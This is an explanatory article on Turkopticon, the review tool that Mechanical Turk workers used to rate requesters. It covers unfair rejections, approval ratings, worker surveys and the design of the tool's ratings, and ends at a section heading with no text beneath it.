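# Turkopticon: how crowd workers rated their employers, and what it teaches about holding AI platforms to account

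## Mechanical Turk and the problem Turkopticon was built to answer

Turkopticon began as a website and browser extension on which workers reviewed the people and companies that hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid computer tasks. Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman built it as they were entering graduate school. Irani came from four years as a designer at Google and Silberman from non-profit organisations in New York, according to *Turkopticon*, Irani's 2025 chapter on the project's history. The name plays on the panopticon, a round prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed around a central watchtower. Prisoners could not tell whether a guard was in the tower, so they had to behave as though one always was. Turkopticon put employers under observation instead. In *Operating an employer reputation system*, their 2016 paper on running the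 project, Silberman and Irani wrote that they hoped the site would hold employers to account and "induce better behavior".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | Amazon launches Mechanical Turk |
| October 2008 | Irani and Silberman build a prototype of Turkopticon |
| January 2009 | Turkopticon launches |
| 2019 | Workers begin to take over the leadership |
| 2024 | Turkopticon extends its work to all data workers, the people who label, check and transcribe material for AI systems |
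| 30 September 2026 | Amazon closes Mechanical Turk |

Some later accounts put the launch in 2008. Two are by organisers, Krystal Kauffman in Turkopticon's *Breaking News*, the 2024 announcement of the wider remit, and Krista Pawloski in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the magazine In These Times. They are probably counting from the prototype, which Silberman and Irani finished three months before the launch.

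### One task, from posting to payment

Mechanical Turk started as an internal tool at Amazon. Vendors kept uploading duplicate entries to the company's product catalogue, and its engineers could not write software that reliably spotted them, so they built a site where employees could mark duplicates in their spare time. Amazon later opened the site to outsiders, added a way of paying people and sold the service under the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence". According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, the name Mechanical Turk refers to a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, which had a chess master hidden inside. Amazon called anyone who posted work a requester and each unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Many workers called themselves Turkers.

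Suppose a company has 10,000 photographs of cars and wants to know the colour of each car. As Amazon explained to new requesters, the job becomes 10,000 separate tasks, one per photograph, and hundreds of workers can do them at once. The company writes a short web form with instructions, sets a price and a time limit, and decides how many workers should look at each photograph. Prices ran from one cent to tens of dollars, though most tasks paid less than 50 cents. One listing that Silberman and Irani reproduce offered 136,725 tasks finding pictures of estate agents, at four cents each. Amazon charged the requester a fee on top, which by 2016 was between 20% and 45% of the payment.

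The company can also limit the work to people in certain countries, people who have passed a test, or people whose past work has been approved often enough. Nobody at the company reads applications or picks individuals, so a requester could get work from thousands of strangers in a few hours.

A worker finds tasks in a long list, which by default shows ten groups to a page. She can sort the list by pay, search it by keyword, and open a preview, which may show the whole task or nothing useful. Once she accepts a task, a timer starts. If the task turns out to be broken or much longer than it looked, she can return it without harming her record, but she gets nothing for the time she spent. Because of this unpaid time, a Turker's effective hourly wage, meaning what she actually earned per hour after counting all her time and any rejected work, could fall well below what she would expect from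 the posted prices.

After she submits, the requester can approve the work, and she gets the money and sometimes a bonus, or reject it, and she gets nothing. If the requester does neither, the system approves the work automatically when a deadline passes. Thirty days was both the default and the longest deadline Amazon allowed. Some of the busier requesters set seven days, or even 24 hours, and workers shared these deadlines so they would know when to expect the money. The thirty-day rule still applied when the platform closed. Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure gave requesters until 30 October to judge the last submissions, after which any that remained would be approved.

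Often nobody at the requesting company looked at the work. Amazon provided a programming interface through which a requester's software could post tasks, collect the answers and approve or reject them. One common set-up sent each photograph to two workers. If both answered "red", the software paid both. If one answered "red" and the other "orange", it sent the photograph to a third worker, paid the two who agreed and rejected the other's answer. Other requesters mixed in test photographs whose answers they already knew. These are sensible ways to check 10,000 answers cheaply, but the majority rule assumes that the dissenter is wrong. If two hasty workers called an orange car red, a careful worker who answered "orange" went unpaid.

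### Why a rejected worker had little recourse

On paper, requesters needed a reason to reject work. The 2014 terms required them to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", a phrase Amazon did not define. By July 2026, Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required them to promise not to reject tasks "without good cause". *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon's page of advice to requesters, went further. It recommended rejection only where a worker was plainly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone for misreading unclear instructions.

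Workers had little recourse against unfair rejections. A requester had to give a written reason for rejecting work, but Silberman and Irani found requesters who typed only "1", "X" or a full stop. Amazon's terms in both 2014 and 2026 disclaimed responsibility for disputes between workers and requesters, on the ground that Amazon only provided the venue and was not a party to the transaction. Workers who complained to Amazon about an unfair rejection typically got a form reply to that effect. Amazon advised workers who thought a rejection was a mistake to contact the requester through a form that passed on the worker's name and email address, but the requester did not have to answer.

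The requester could also keep the rejected work. Under the 2026 agreement, the requester owned an answer as soon as the worker had done the task, whether or not payment followed. Silberman and Irani argue that this "effectively legalized wage theft", because nobody except the requester could tell whether a rejection was theft or an ordinary use of the site. They grant in the same paper that rejection did fairly well at what most people took to be its purpose, which was to stop workers from submitting rubbish and collecting the money.

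Amazon also required workers to agree that they were independent contractors. Under that label, they had no right to a minimum wage, sick pay, holiday pay or compensation for injury, though a court might not have accepted it. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew Research Center study that found more than half of Turkers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

A dissatisfied worker could leave, but Amazon would hardly have noticed. In 2011 it counted more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries. Researchers estimated that only around 50,000 were active, but that was still plenty to replace anyone who left. Some workers also could not realistically leave. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the site in 2015 after an illness made it necessary to work from home. In a survey of 1,000 workers in February 2010,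 25% of the Indian respondents and 13% of the American ones called it their main source of income. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010), who report those figures in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, did not think workers would be better off without Mechanical Turk. They quote an exchange on a workers' forum from late 2009, in which one person worried that Amazon might shut the service down and another begged the first not to say so.

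### The approval rating

A rejected task often hurt a worker more by lowering their approval rating than by costing them a few cents. The rating was the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had approved, given as a whole number. Because a single rejection can change a beginner's percentage a lot, Amazon set the rating at 100% for anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 tasks, as it explained in *QualificationRequirement*, a page of its technical documentation.

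Requesters used the score to screen workers. Amazon's *Managing qualification types* gives the example of requiring 95% or greater. By default, workers who fell short could preview a task but not accept it. A stricter setting also blocked the preview, and the strictest hid the task from their search results as well. Although newcomers automatically had a score of 100%, requesters could still exclude them by requiring a minimum number of approved tasks.

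Rejections did the most damage to workers with short records. Suppose a worker with 500 approved tasks and no rejections does 50 tasks for an unfamiliar requester, who rejects them all. Her rating drops from 100% to about 91% (500 out of 550), and she can no longer take any task that requires 95%. To get back to 95%, she needs another 450 approvals without a single rejection, because 50 rejections are 5% of 1,000 submissions. A worker with 100,000 approved tasks would still have a rating above 99.9% after the same 50 rejections. Irani writes that workers with short histories could lose access to most of the site this way and had to take the worst-paid tasks to repair their scores. Mass rejections, in which one requester refuses a whole batch, later became the main target of the workers' campaigning for this reason.

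Amazon warned requesters that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating" and avoid requesters who reject work unfairly. In effect, Amazon was claiming that the market would discipline bad requesters, but that works only if workers know which requesters are bad. Amazon gave requesters a score for every worker but, as Silberman, Irani and Ross pointed out, did not show workers how often a given requester rejected work.

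Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist who studied the site, argued in 2010 that this sort of ignorance was harming the whole market. Requesters who could not tell good workers from bad paid everyone as if they were bad. Good workers then left, which gave requesters more reason to keep pay low. After a few encounters with scammers, good workers also avoided every requester they did not know, so honest new requesters got only poor work and gave up. Ipeirotis later thought that Amazon's changes had improved matters. Silberman and Irani were not convinced that the changes had helped workers, partly because workers made much the same complaints in a 2013 survey as they had in 2008.

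### Why requesters did not answer

Many of those complaints were that requesters did not reply. In *Turkopticon*, a 2013 conference paper by Irani and Silberman, the large-scale requester Dahn Tamir explains that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker had earned, so the process had to run "on autopilot as an algorithmic system". Irani heard the same reason from several employers. If a requester pays an office employee $20 an hour, four cents buys about seven seconds of that employee's time, which is not enough to open the message. Some requesters also had a thousand workers each.

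This calculation is hard to fault for a single task, but it leaves out the approval rating, which was often what the worker was writing about. One worker, angry that Amazon took requesters' money and would not deal with injustices on its site, wrote to Irani, "I don't care about the penny I didn't earn." The calculation also counts each message as a separate cost, when a bug in the checking software might have affected hundreds of people and one reply on a workers' forum could have reached most of them. At least one employer did find complaints useful in bulk. Rick, the chief executive of a crowdsourcing start-up, told Irani that when a particular test of correctness drew a lot of disputes, the team would look into revising the algorithm. They rarely changed the decisions it had already made, so the complaints did little for the workers who had sent them.

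Researchers call this way of running a workforce algorithmic management, meaning that software assigns, judges, pays or dismisses workers with little human involvement. Irani and Silberman object that on Mechanical Turk it ruled out accountability towards individual workers. Accountability requires those with power to explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A requester who types "X" has explained nothing. Amazon could have judged the dispute but declined to. The only consequence a worker could impose was to stop working for that requester, and one person among thousands could do so unnoticed. Amazon's own decisions were no easier to question. It awarded some workers a "Masters" qualification using statistical models it did not publish, and workers could not apply for it. The standard web form reserved tasks for Masters unless the requester found the setting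 and changed it.

Irani and Silberman borrowed from participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it and share in the decisions. The approach comes from Scandinavia, where designers worked for years with trade unions and other worker groups as employers computerised the workers' jobs. According to *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016), it sought more power for workers at the levels of the computer system, the organisation's processes and the law. Turkers in 2008 had no union for designers to work with, and the two graduate students had no say over Amazon's procedures or its contract. But they could build their own software and attach it to Amazon's pages from outside. To find out what it should do, they posted a task on Mechanical Turk and paid workers to answer it.

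## Asking workers what the tool should do

In October 2008 Irani posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid workers to write a haiku on any subject. Forty-nine workers agreed to let her publish their poems, and five of those poems touched on the uncertainty of getting paid. One included the line "You may get paid, maybe not." Silberman writes in *What's Fair?*, an account of the project's first sixteen months, that the two had already wondered about Amazon's promise that requesters need pay only when satisfied. The poems suggested that workers worried about it too, so Irani and Silberman posted a second task to find out more.

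### The Workers' Bill of Rights

In the new task, Irani and Silberman asked workers to write a "Workers' Bill of Rights" from their own point of view. They chose a single, deliberately provocative open question over a neutral set of questions because they could reach workers only through a web form, where, in their experience, people on piece rates gave short answers to open questions. The provocative question brought stronger and more detailed replies. They also asked for permission to publish each reply on the web, hoping to bring workers into contact with outsiders who cared about crowdsourcing. The project had grown out of activist art, and they wanted to start an argument at least as much as to measure opinion.

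Sixty-seven workers agreed to publication. Irani and Silberman then sorted the answers by subject.

| What workers raised | Answers, out of 67 |
|---|---|
| Unfair or arbitrary rejection | 35 |
| Slow payment | 26 |
| Fair pay in general | 14 |
| Requesters or Amazon not responding to concerns | 8 |
| A minimum wage, or a minimum payment per task | 7 |

One answer could count under several headings. The two published accounts differ slightly on pay. Silberman's account includes people who asked for a minimum wage in the 14, while the 2013 paper lists them as if they were a separate group. So between 14 and 21 workers mentioned pay, and probably 14.

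Workers answered without a list of options, so each figure is a minimum. Someone who wrote only about rejections may have cared just as much about slow payment. The wording of the question also affected the answers, and the haikus give a rough idea of how much. When workers could write a haiku about anything, one in ten brought up uncertain payment. When they were asked about their rights, about half complained of unfair rejection. Some workers raised the complaint unprompted, but 35 out of 67 is a poor estimate of how many Turkers would have made it in an ordinary survey.

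One worker who replied wanted requesters to decide on submitted work within a week, after which Amazon would pay the worker from a deposit the requester had put down as insurance. Another was enraged by tasks that paid a penny for 15 minutes' work, or four cents an hour. Because Turkers lived in such different economies, this worker would have accepted a minimum of about $3 an hour, with exceptions for student research and non-profits. Some workers suspected they were helping to produce spam and wanted to know what requesters did with their work.

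### Choosing what to build when workers disagreed

Several respondents asked for a union, and several others volunteered that they disliked unions. Some cared about quick responses and others did not. Some wanted a forum to air concerns without censorship or condescension, while others wanted steady working relationships with the busiest requesters. Three liked the site as it was and thought its design suited independent contractors who had chosen the work. Irani and Silberman had started out hostile to cutting jobs into tiny temporary pieces. They found that for each worker who needed the money for rent or groceries, another was doing the work for fun.

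To turn these answers into a design, they borrowed an idea from Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science and technology. Critics had objected that socialist feminists treated white women's experience as though all women shared it. Haraway responded by looking for partial connections, which are alliances based on a common cause rather than a common experience or identity. On Mechanical Turk, that meant looking for complaints that workers shared even when they agreed on little else. Turkers who want a union and Turkers who loathe unions both lose money when a requester rejects good work, and they can warn each other about that requester without changing their views on unions.

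Silberman lists the problems they picked: arbitrary rejections with no recourse, requesters who did not answer, late decisions, low pay for the time tasks took, and a lack of information about requesters. They first planned a system for reporting requesters who seemed to reject honest work systematically, but then decided it would be more useful to let workers review any requester they had worked for.

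Agreement on a problem did not give them the power to fix it. One of the fullest replies to the survey asked for seven things:

- clear instructions
- payment for work that followed them
- prompt payment
- an explanation for each rejection
- a right of appeal
- a way to ask for clarification
- a view of each requester's approval rate

Six of these needed requesters or Amazon to behave differently. The two students could attempt only the last, and without access to Amazon's figures, they had to collect reports from workers.

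A builder who chooses by common ground will also tend to avoid issues that divide people, even important ones. In a talk given about five years into the project, Silberman said that many American workers did not want a minimum wage because they feared it would mean less work, and that they got very angry with people who called for regulation. Turkopticon let workers rate a requester's pay without anyone having to define a fair rate. People on both sides could use it, but their disagreement carried over into the ratings. Irani and Silberman observed that a worker in India might consider $2 an hour generous while an American might balk at it.

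### The 2020 priority survey

Workers chose in much the same way twelve years later, when they had begun to run Turkopticon themselves. In November 2020, Turkopticon's *Newsletter 6* (2020) invited readers to fill in an "Issue Survey" and so help decide what the group should work on. According to Irani's 2025 chapter, organisers sent their surveys out through workers' forums and to people who used the tool, so this time workers did not have to find them among the paid tasks. The surveys asked which issues workers cared about and how they ranked them. The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that mass rejections were unfair and had to stop, and the organisers made ending them their campaign.

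By working on an issue that few Turkers disputed, the organisers could also get to know the forum moderators and win over a wider group of workers. They hoped to draw on those relationships later, when they took up questions that divided people.

Rejection was the workers' top concern in both periods, even though the people asking and the way they asked had changed. Turkopticon's website presents the concern as mass rejections both times, which oversimplifies a little, because the 35 complaints in 2008 covered every sort of unfair or arbitrary rejection.

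Well-meaning requesters, including academics, wanted a quick answer to the question "what is a good minimum wage?", but the organisers were wary of it. Irani's chapter gives two reasons. Workers in general would not have accepted any answer as legitimate. And asking people who did not yet trust one another, with nobody to guide the discussion, could set off what workers called "mega-drama". Many of their forums had formed when an older one split after a quarrel.

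Averaging survey answers can also misrepresent workers. If half the respondents say $3 an hour and half say $10, the average is $6.50. Nobody proposed that figure, and it is below the US federal minimum wage, but a requester could quote it as what Turkers want.

Waiting for a proper discussion risks never having one, and workers did care about pay. *Five small surveys on Mechanical Turk* (Silberman, 2017) reports what American Turkers thought a union or non-profit could usefully do for them, and working with requesters to raise pay was among the top three answers. It seems workers could agree on wanting higher pay while disagreeing about a legal minimum. The organisers' objection is a good reason not to ask for a bare number, but it doesn't justify leaving pay out of a survey.

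The organisers had already tried following a survey with a discussion. Turkopticon's *Welcome to our 2nd Newsletter* reports that almost 200 workers answered their questions about the pandemic in 2020. Of these, 91% said they would welcome support from the government, 76% from Amazon and 53% from charity. The organisers published the results and invited workers to a meeting to talk in small groups and then set the group's priorities together.

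### Who was missing from the answers

A survey posted as a task reaches only people who are still on the platform. Irani and Silberman's survey missed workers who had already quit after a run of rejections, so its figures may understate the top complaint. A builder can check for this by asking the same question of people who have left, through forums or old email addresses, and comparing the answers.

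Surveys of a tool's users also tend to miss people who gave it up. In Turkopticon's 2016 community survey, 78.8% of respondents were satisfied with the tool, but 90.9% were current users, and people who had dropped it in annoyance had little reason to reply. Comparing the answers of the 97 non-users with those of the 968 users would give a first idea of how much their views differ. About a third of those who started the survey did not finish it, and a builder can also check whether their early answers differ from everyone else's.

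Some workers were still around but could not take the task. Silberman's talk says requesters demand a 95% approval rating by default. A builder who leaves that setting on will not hear from the workers whom rejections have hurt most. The builder can check by removing the requirement, asking people for their rating and seeing whether anyone below 95% replies. Suspended workers could not do any tasks. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) describes a woman who lost her account for two weeks after Amazon's software noticed her and her son working on the same wifi network. Amazon admitted the mistake only after Turkopticon took up the case. The organisers had helped to get 27 accounts reinstated by November 2020, so they at least knew whom to ask about suspensions.

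Workers with little English are easy to miss too, particularly with an open question, which takes more writing than ticking boxes. If replies from some countries are few or very short, a builder can offer the question in another language and see who replies. Turkopticon's organisers later did something similar in their online meetings. Their *Newsletter 18* (2022) mentions a Spanish-speaking team member, a translation website, and text chat for when the sound was a problem.

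Even a good sample goes out of date. According to *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, residents of India made up 5% of respondents to a survey of Turkers in November 2008 and 46% by February 2010. The founders had asked their question of a mostly American workforce, and within about a year and a half nearly half the workers lived in India. A builder who records where respondents live can compare that with newer figures for the whole workforce to see when to ask again. Irani asked workers the Bill of Rights question again in 2013.

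### What paying for answers can distort

A low survey fee puts off the workers who depend most on the work. Between 2008 and 2010 the founders also surveyed Turkers about their backgrounds, and about 20% said they relied on the income for basic needs. Workers later told them that the survey had paid too little to attract professionals, and Silberman concluded that the true share was probably higher. Posting the same survey at two fees would test this, since the share of dependent workers should be larger at the higher fee if he was right.

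Piece rates also reward speed. Silberman found that many workers rushed through surveys, but when he introduced himself as one of Turkopticon's developers, he got long written replies and several offers of interviews. Trust must have accounted for some of the difference, but some may have been gratitude, which is less helpful to a developer who wants to hear what is wrong. A developer can compare the length and tone of replies to a signed task with those to an anonymous one.

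The people who ran the 2008 survey were requesters, so they could have rejected any answer, including a complaint about rejections. They also wanted to publish what workers wrote. Anyone afraid of retaliation had a reason to soften the reply or withhold permission to publish it, and the 67 are only those who gave permission. It would help to promise in the task itself to pay for every answer. A builder should also count how many workers refuse permission and read their replies privately. If those replies are angrier than the published ones, the published set makes workers seem less angry than they are.

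### Who made the decisions

Even a perfect sample of workers would have left the decisions to Irani and Silberman, who sorted the workers' complaints, decided which to act on and chose the form of the tool. They chose a Firefox add-on after a developer at Dolores Labs, a company that helped requesters use Mechanical Turk, told them that more than two-thirds of the workers in its data used Firefox. They also made some early changes without asking workers or explaining why, which Silberman called a "bad mistake" in his talk. He advised developers to keep listening, but he and Irani both had research jobs and little time to act on what they heard. Writing as Irani-Silberman in *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, they admitted, "Workers want new features and we often fail to deliver."

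Irani and Silberman later discussed the wider criticism that designers who speak up for users present themselves as neutral go-betweens while making choices of their own. This is hard to see from inside a project, because designers who sincerely consult people can feel that they are only carrying out those people's wishes. Researchers have built scales for judging how much say participants have, but a simpler check is to look for a decision that changed because workers took part. One such decision came in 2019, when Irani had a grant to hire an organiser for Turkopticon. She and Silberman invited everyone who had ever contributed to the site to a series of workshops, and forty workers came. Together they decided to spend the money instead on training Turkers and their allies to do the organising themselves.

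## Designing the ratings and showing them where workers choose tasks

The founders identified five problems in the workers' answers and turned four of them into ratings. The fifth, a general lack of information about requesters, was the reason for having a review site at all. Reviewers scored each requester from 1 to 5 on each rating, and the questions Irani and Silberman wrote closely follow the workers' complaints.

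| Rating | Complaint behind it (answers out of 67) | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unfair or arbitrary rejection (35) | How fair has this requester been in approving or rejecting your work? |
| Promptness | Slow payment (26) | How promptly has this requester approved your work and paid? |
| Generosity | Low pay (14 on fair pay in general) | How well has this requester paid for the amount of time their HITs take? |
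| Communicativity | No response to concerns (8) | How responsive has this requester been to communications or concerns you have raised? |

All four ratings had equal space on the form, although far more workers had complained about rejections than about requesters who did not reply. Reviewers could skip a rating. Turkopticon (2014) told them to leave communicativity blank if they had never needed to contact the requester. When nobody had rated a requester on some quality, the score appeared as 0, and the founders had to explain that 0 meant there was no data.

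Reviewers also had to write a comment. Readers could not check whether a stranger had worked for a requester, but a detailed account gave them something to judge and could cover what the numerical ratings left out. Requiring a comment did not guarantee a useful one, just as requiring requesters to explain rejections had not stopped some from typing "X". In December 2013, a worker quoted by Silberman and Irani complained on Reddit about having to look for a reviewer "who actually left a comment", so some reviewers were probably entering similarly meaningless text.

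### Why there were four scores

Irani and Silberman kept the scores separate because workers wanted different things from a requester. Suppose one requester pays well but takes the full thirty days, and another pays badly but within a day. A single star rating, like those on many review sites, could give both 3 out of 5. With separate scores, a worker who needs grocery money by Friday can choose the faster payer, and someone who can wait can choose the better-paying requester.

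The founders did not much like using numbers. Other researchers in their field had argued that numerical models of social life leave out whatever does not fit, and that powerful organisations then make policy as if the models were accurate. Irani and Silberman used scores anyway and called this "tactical quantification". By this they meant using numbers because they are "partial, fast, and cheap" and good enough in a difficult situation, without believing that they are more accurate or rational than other kinds of description.

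Amazon built Mechanical Turk for speed and scale. A worker might do tasks for many requesters in one sitting, and she had no time to read a page of testimony about each of them. The founders feared that a tool at odds with this way of working would not attract or keep users. They describe the ratings as a compromise between their own values and the platform's work practices. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who study systems of classification, use "torque" for the way official categories twist the lives of people who do not fit them. The founders borrow the term to describe how Amazon's system twisted their design.

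This argument works well when a worker is choosing her next task. She mostly needs a rough warning, and if the numbers look odd she can read the comments. It works less well when people compare requesters closely, because a 4 from one group of reviewers may not mean the same as a 4 from another. That became the main problem with the generosity score.

### Putting the scores on Amazon's own pages

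The extension, first for Firefox and later for Chrome as well, changed what workers saw on Mechanical Turk. It worked like this:

1. The worker opens a page on Mechanical Turk, such as the list of tasks. The extension searches the page's underlying code for links whose addresses contain a requester's identifier, the string of letters and digits that Amazon gave each account.
2. It works out which of these links is the requester's name and puts a small button beside it.
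3. It asks Turkopticon's server what reviewers have reported about that requester. The answer loads in the background while the browser draws the rest of the page.
4. When the worker moves the mouse over the button, a panel opens with the average scores and a link to the full reviews.
5. Another link in the panel opens a review form, with the requester's identifier already filled in.

Amazon did not have to agree to any of this, because the extension ran in the worker's own browser.

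The identifier mattered because requesters could change their names. According to Turkopticon's 2014 guide, a review without an identifier did not count towards the averages the extension showed. New scores took about 20 minutes to reach those averages because the server reused stored results to save work.

Workers already shared information about requesters on forums such as Turker Nation, which had a "Requesters Hall of Fame/Shame". But a worker had to register, leave the task list and search the forum, and nobody paid her for that time. If a task pays 10 cents and takes one minute, she earns $6 an hour. If she first spends two minutes looking up the requester, she earns $2 an hour. Checking makes sense before a batch of 500 tasks, but on one small task she can lose more by checking than she risks by not checking. With the button beside the requester's name, a check took about a second.

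The button also appeared on the pages where workers checked whether a requester had approved and paid for their work, so a worker who found a rejection could write about it immediately. Some workers posted earlier, warning about a broken task and leaving the scores blank. Many reviewed a task as soon as they finished it, then edited the review once they knew whether they would be paid.

Irani and Silberman did not test the placement separately from the reviews, so the case for it is based mostly on arithmetic like this and on how many people installed the extension. Even with this placement, some workers did not read the reviews before accepting tasks. Silberman and Irani report that "I should have read the reviews here before working for this requester" was a common remark in unfavourable reviews.

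Attaching software to other companies' products also made work for the founders. *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure* (Irani and Silberman, 2014) describes how they scrambled in the summer of 2013 when Firefox changed its security rules for add-ons. The project later moved to a userscript, a small script that runs inside a general-purpose script manager such as Tampermonkey. *Turking Scripts by clickhappier* lists it with about 59,000 installations and a last update in November 2023.

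### Three hundred reviews to start with

A review site with no reviews is useless to its first visitors, who then have no reason to come back and write any. Dolores Labs solved this for the founders by posting a task that paid workers to review a list of prominent requesters. The task produced 300 reviews, so the first people to install Turkopticon could already read about requesters.

The company's co-founder, Lukas Biewald, wanted Turkopticon to succeed because he thought workers knew too little about requesters, and that fixing this would make the market fairer and benefit the whole industry. Neglectful requesters would have to improve, and decent ones, among whom he counted his own company, would attract more workers. According to Irani and Silberman, he promoted the tool in a footer on his company's tasks and invited the founders to present it at a San Francisco meetup, where the Amazon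 manager in charge of Mechanical Turk was in the audience.

The founders had built Turkopticon partly to draw attention to exploitation, and they called the alliance a "double-edged sword". They and Biewald could both want workers to have the reviews but expect different things from them. Reviews should largely fix the problem if it is only that workers cannot tell good requesters from bad. The founders leaned towards the view that there are far more workers than decent tasks, so a worker can know exactly who pays badly and still have to take the job. They later worried that by making Mechanical Turk safer for workers they were also helping to legitimise it.

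Dolores Labs, a requester, had paid for the first reviews. This was an obvious conflict of interest, but it does not seem to have done lasting harm, since workers clearly did not review the company gently. Dolores Labs renamed itself CrowdFlower, and by 2011 workers knew it for tasks that paid uniformly badly. It stopped posting on Mechanical Turk in late 2013, a year after a worker sued it over pay below the minimum wage. By 2016 it had more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other requester, though part of the reason must be that it was one of the busiest requesters ever.

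### How many people used it

| | 2013 paper | 2014 article | January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | not given | more than 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Extension | over 7,000 installations | not given | about 35,000 users |
| Reviews | not given | 110,000 | 290,000 |
| Requesters reviewed | not given | 24,000 | 42,000 |

The 56,000 accounts slightly exceed the roughly 50,000 Turkers researchers thought were active at the time. But accounts accumulate as people come and go, so not every Turker necessarily had one. Silberman and Irani thought that most professional Turkers used the tool.

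Roughly one in twenty visitors to the website wrote reviews. In an average month, it had about 20,000 different visitors, and about 1,000 workers posted about 5,000 reviews. Most reviewers posted only one, a dozen or so posted more than 50, and one or two posted more than 100.

Irani's 2025 chapter gives a much higher figure of 20,000 workers a month writing reviews at the project's peak. This is probably the old figure for visitors, misremembered. At one review each a month, 20,000 people would have written 240,000 reviews in a year, but the site took seven years to collect 290,000. The chapter does not date the peak, so there could have been a later surge, but the number of reviewers would have had to grow twentyfold.

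Because fewer workers wrote reviews than read them, many of the averages that workers saw next to a requester's name came from a handful of people. The 290,000 reviews work out at about seven per requester, and the most active requesters must have had far more than that. If six reviewers give a requester 4 for generosity and a seventh gives it 1, the average falls to about 3.6. A worker could not tell from that number whether the seventh reviewer had found a real problem or just had different expectations.

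### What a 4 for generosity meant

Turkopticon did not tell reviewers what counted as a good score. The first instruction on the form was "Give the ratings you feel best describe your experience." Silberman and Irani think leaving the scores undefined helped in the early years, because workers had to compare experiences and work out together how requesters behaved and what they should put up with. Regular users settled on a rough shared standard, but newcomers did not know it, and some people who did disagreed with it.

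The worker who complained on Reddit in 2013 called the newcomers incompetent, objecting in particular to reviewers who thought that "$1/1 hour deserves a 5/5 score", and accused people of scoring a requester on all four ratings because of one thing that had gone well or badly. As a result, anyone who wanted to know whether a task was worth doing had to open the full reviews and look for a reviewer with similar standards. This is a serious complaint about this design in particular, because the founders had accepted crude numbers for being quick to read, and that advantage was lost if workers had to check the numbers against the comments every time.

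Reviewers also used the fairness score for many things besides approvals and rejections. The founders had added a box for reporting requesters who broke Amazon's terms, and some workers ticked it after a rejection they thought unfair, even though the requester had broken no rule. Volunteer moderators then asked them to correct the review so that other workers would not avoid the task needlessly. Some reviewers posted deliberately false reviews, which is a separate problem from honest people using a scale differently.

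An invented example shows how much a generosity score could hide. Requester A pays 10 cents for a task that takes three minutes and rejects 10% of the work. Requester B pays 50 cents for a task that takes four minutes and rejects 4%. A worker's effective hourly wage from each, leaving aside the time she spends looking for tasks, is

pay per task × share of work approved × 60 ÷ minutes per task

| | Requester A | Requester B |
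|---|---|---|
| Pay per task | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Minutes per task | 3 | 4 |
| Hourly pay before rejections | $2.00 | $7.50 |
| Share approved | 90% | 96% |
| Effective hourly wage | $1.80 | $7.20 |
| Generosity scores from five reviewers | 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| Average score | 4 | 4 |

Workers who find $2 an hour insulting tend to skip employer A, so most of the people who review it think the pay is fine. Employer B's reviewers are used to better pay and rate it as decent but not special. All ten reviewers are being honest, but a worker who sees a 4 beside both names and picks A for an eight-hour day earns $14.40, when she could have earned $57.60 from B.

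Workers choosing between requesters also need to know about rejections, because the average hourly wage doesn't show how rejections are distributed. A 10% rejection rate might mean that every worker has one task in ten rejected, or that one worker in ten has every task rejected. The average wage is the same either way, but in the second case those workers lose a day's pay, and their approval ratings may keep them out of better tasks for weeks.

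### Asking for facts

In the spring of 2014 people on Turkopticon's mailing list discussed replacing most of the scores with questions that had definite answers. A reviewer would report how long the requester had taken to pay instead of rating promptness, and would give the price of the task and the time it took instead of rating generosity. By the autumn of 2015 there was a draft of a new form on which reviewers would describe a particular task, since one requester might post many kinds at very different rates.

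Fairness was the hardest score to replace, because whether a rejection was fair is a matter of judgement. The draft first asked a factual question, whether the requester had rejected the work, and then asked whether the worker thought the rejection was fair, with the options "yes", "maybe" and "no". It replaced the communicativity score by asking whether the worker had tried to contact the requester and whether she was satisfied with the reply. Reviewers could also tick boxes to report that a task was broken, deceptive or against Amazon's terms, but had to explain why if they did. Other comments became optional.

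The extension could have used the answers to calculate an average hourly wage, a rejection rate and the usual wait for a decision. It could also have alerted workers to pay cuts by comparing a task's current price with the average price that reviewers reported. The design would have added more than a dozen pieces of information to each entry in the task list.

Silberman and Irani took this as a sign of how much workers wanted to know about a requester before choosing a task. It may also reflect who was on the mailing list, since people who join a discussion about a review form are likely to be keener than the typical reviewer, who wrote one review a month. A worker reviewing a single task could face nine questions, while the old form had four scores and a comment. The extra questions might have led some workers to stop reviewing, and the site had only about 1,000 reviewers a month, too few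 to lose many.

Factual questions also don't stop ratings from being skewed by who chooses to answer. In Turkopticon's *Newsletter 5* (2020), a moderator admitted to being much quicker to post a bad review than a good one, and thought many reviewers were the same. Suppose requester B rejects 40 of 1,000 workers, or 4%. If half of the rejected workers write reviews but only one in twenty of the others do, the site gets 20 reports of rejection and 48 of approval. The reported rejection rate is then 29%, even though every report is true. Amazon knew requesters' real rejection rates, but workers could not see them.

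Software could have collected some of the facts without relying on volunteers. In 2010 and 2011, an economist wrote code for a version of Turkopticon that anonymously recorded how long tasks took, so that workers could see actual wages. Workers worried about their privacy, and the developers removed the feature, which Turkopticon's *FAQ* calls "a mistake". The worry is easy to understand, because the software looked a lot like a tool for timing workers for somebody else's benefit. TurkerView, a later commercial tool, went back to tracking work and charged workers for the data.

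### What the new version kept

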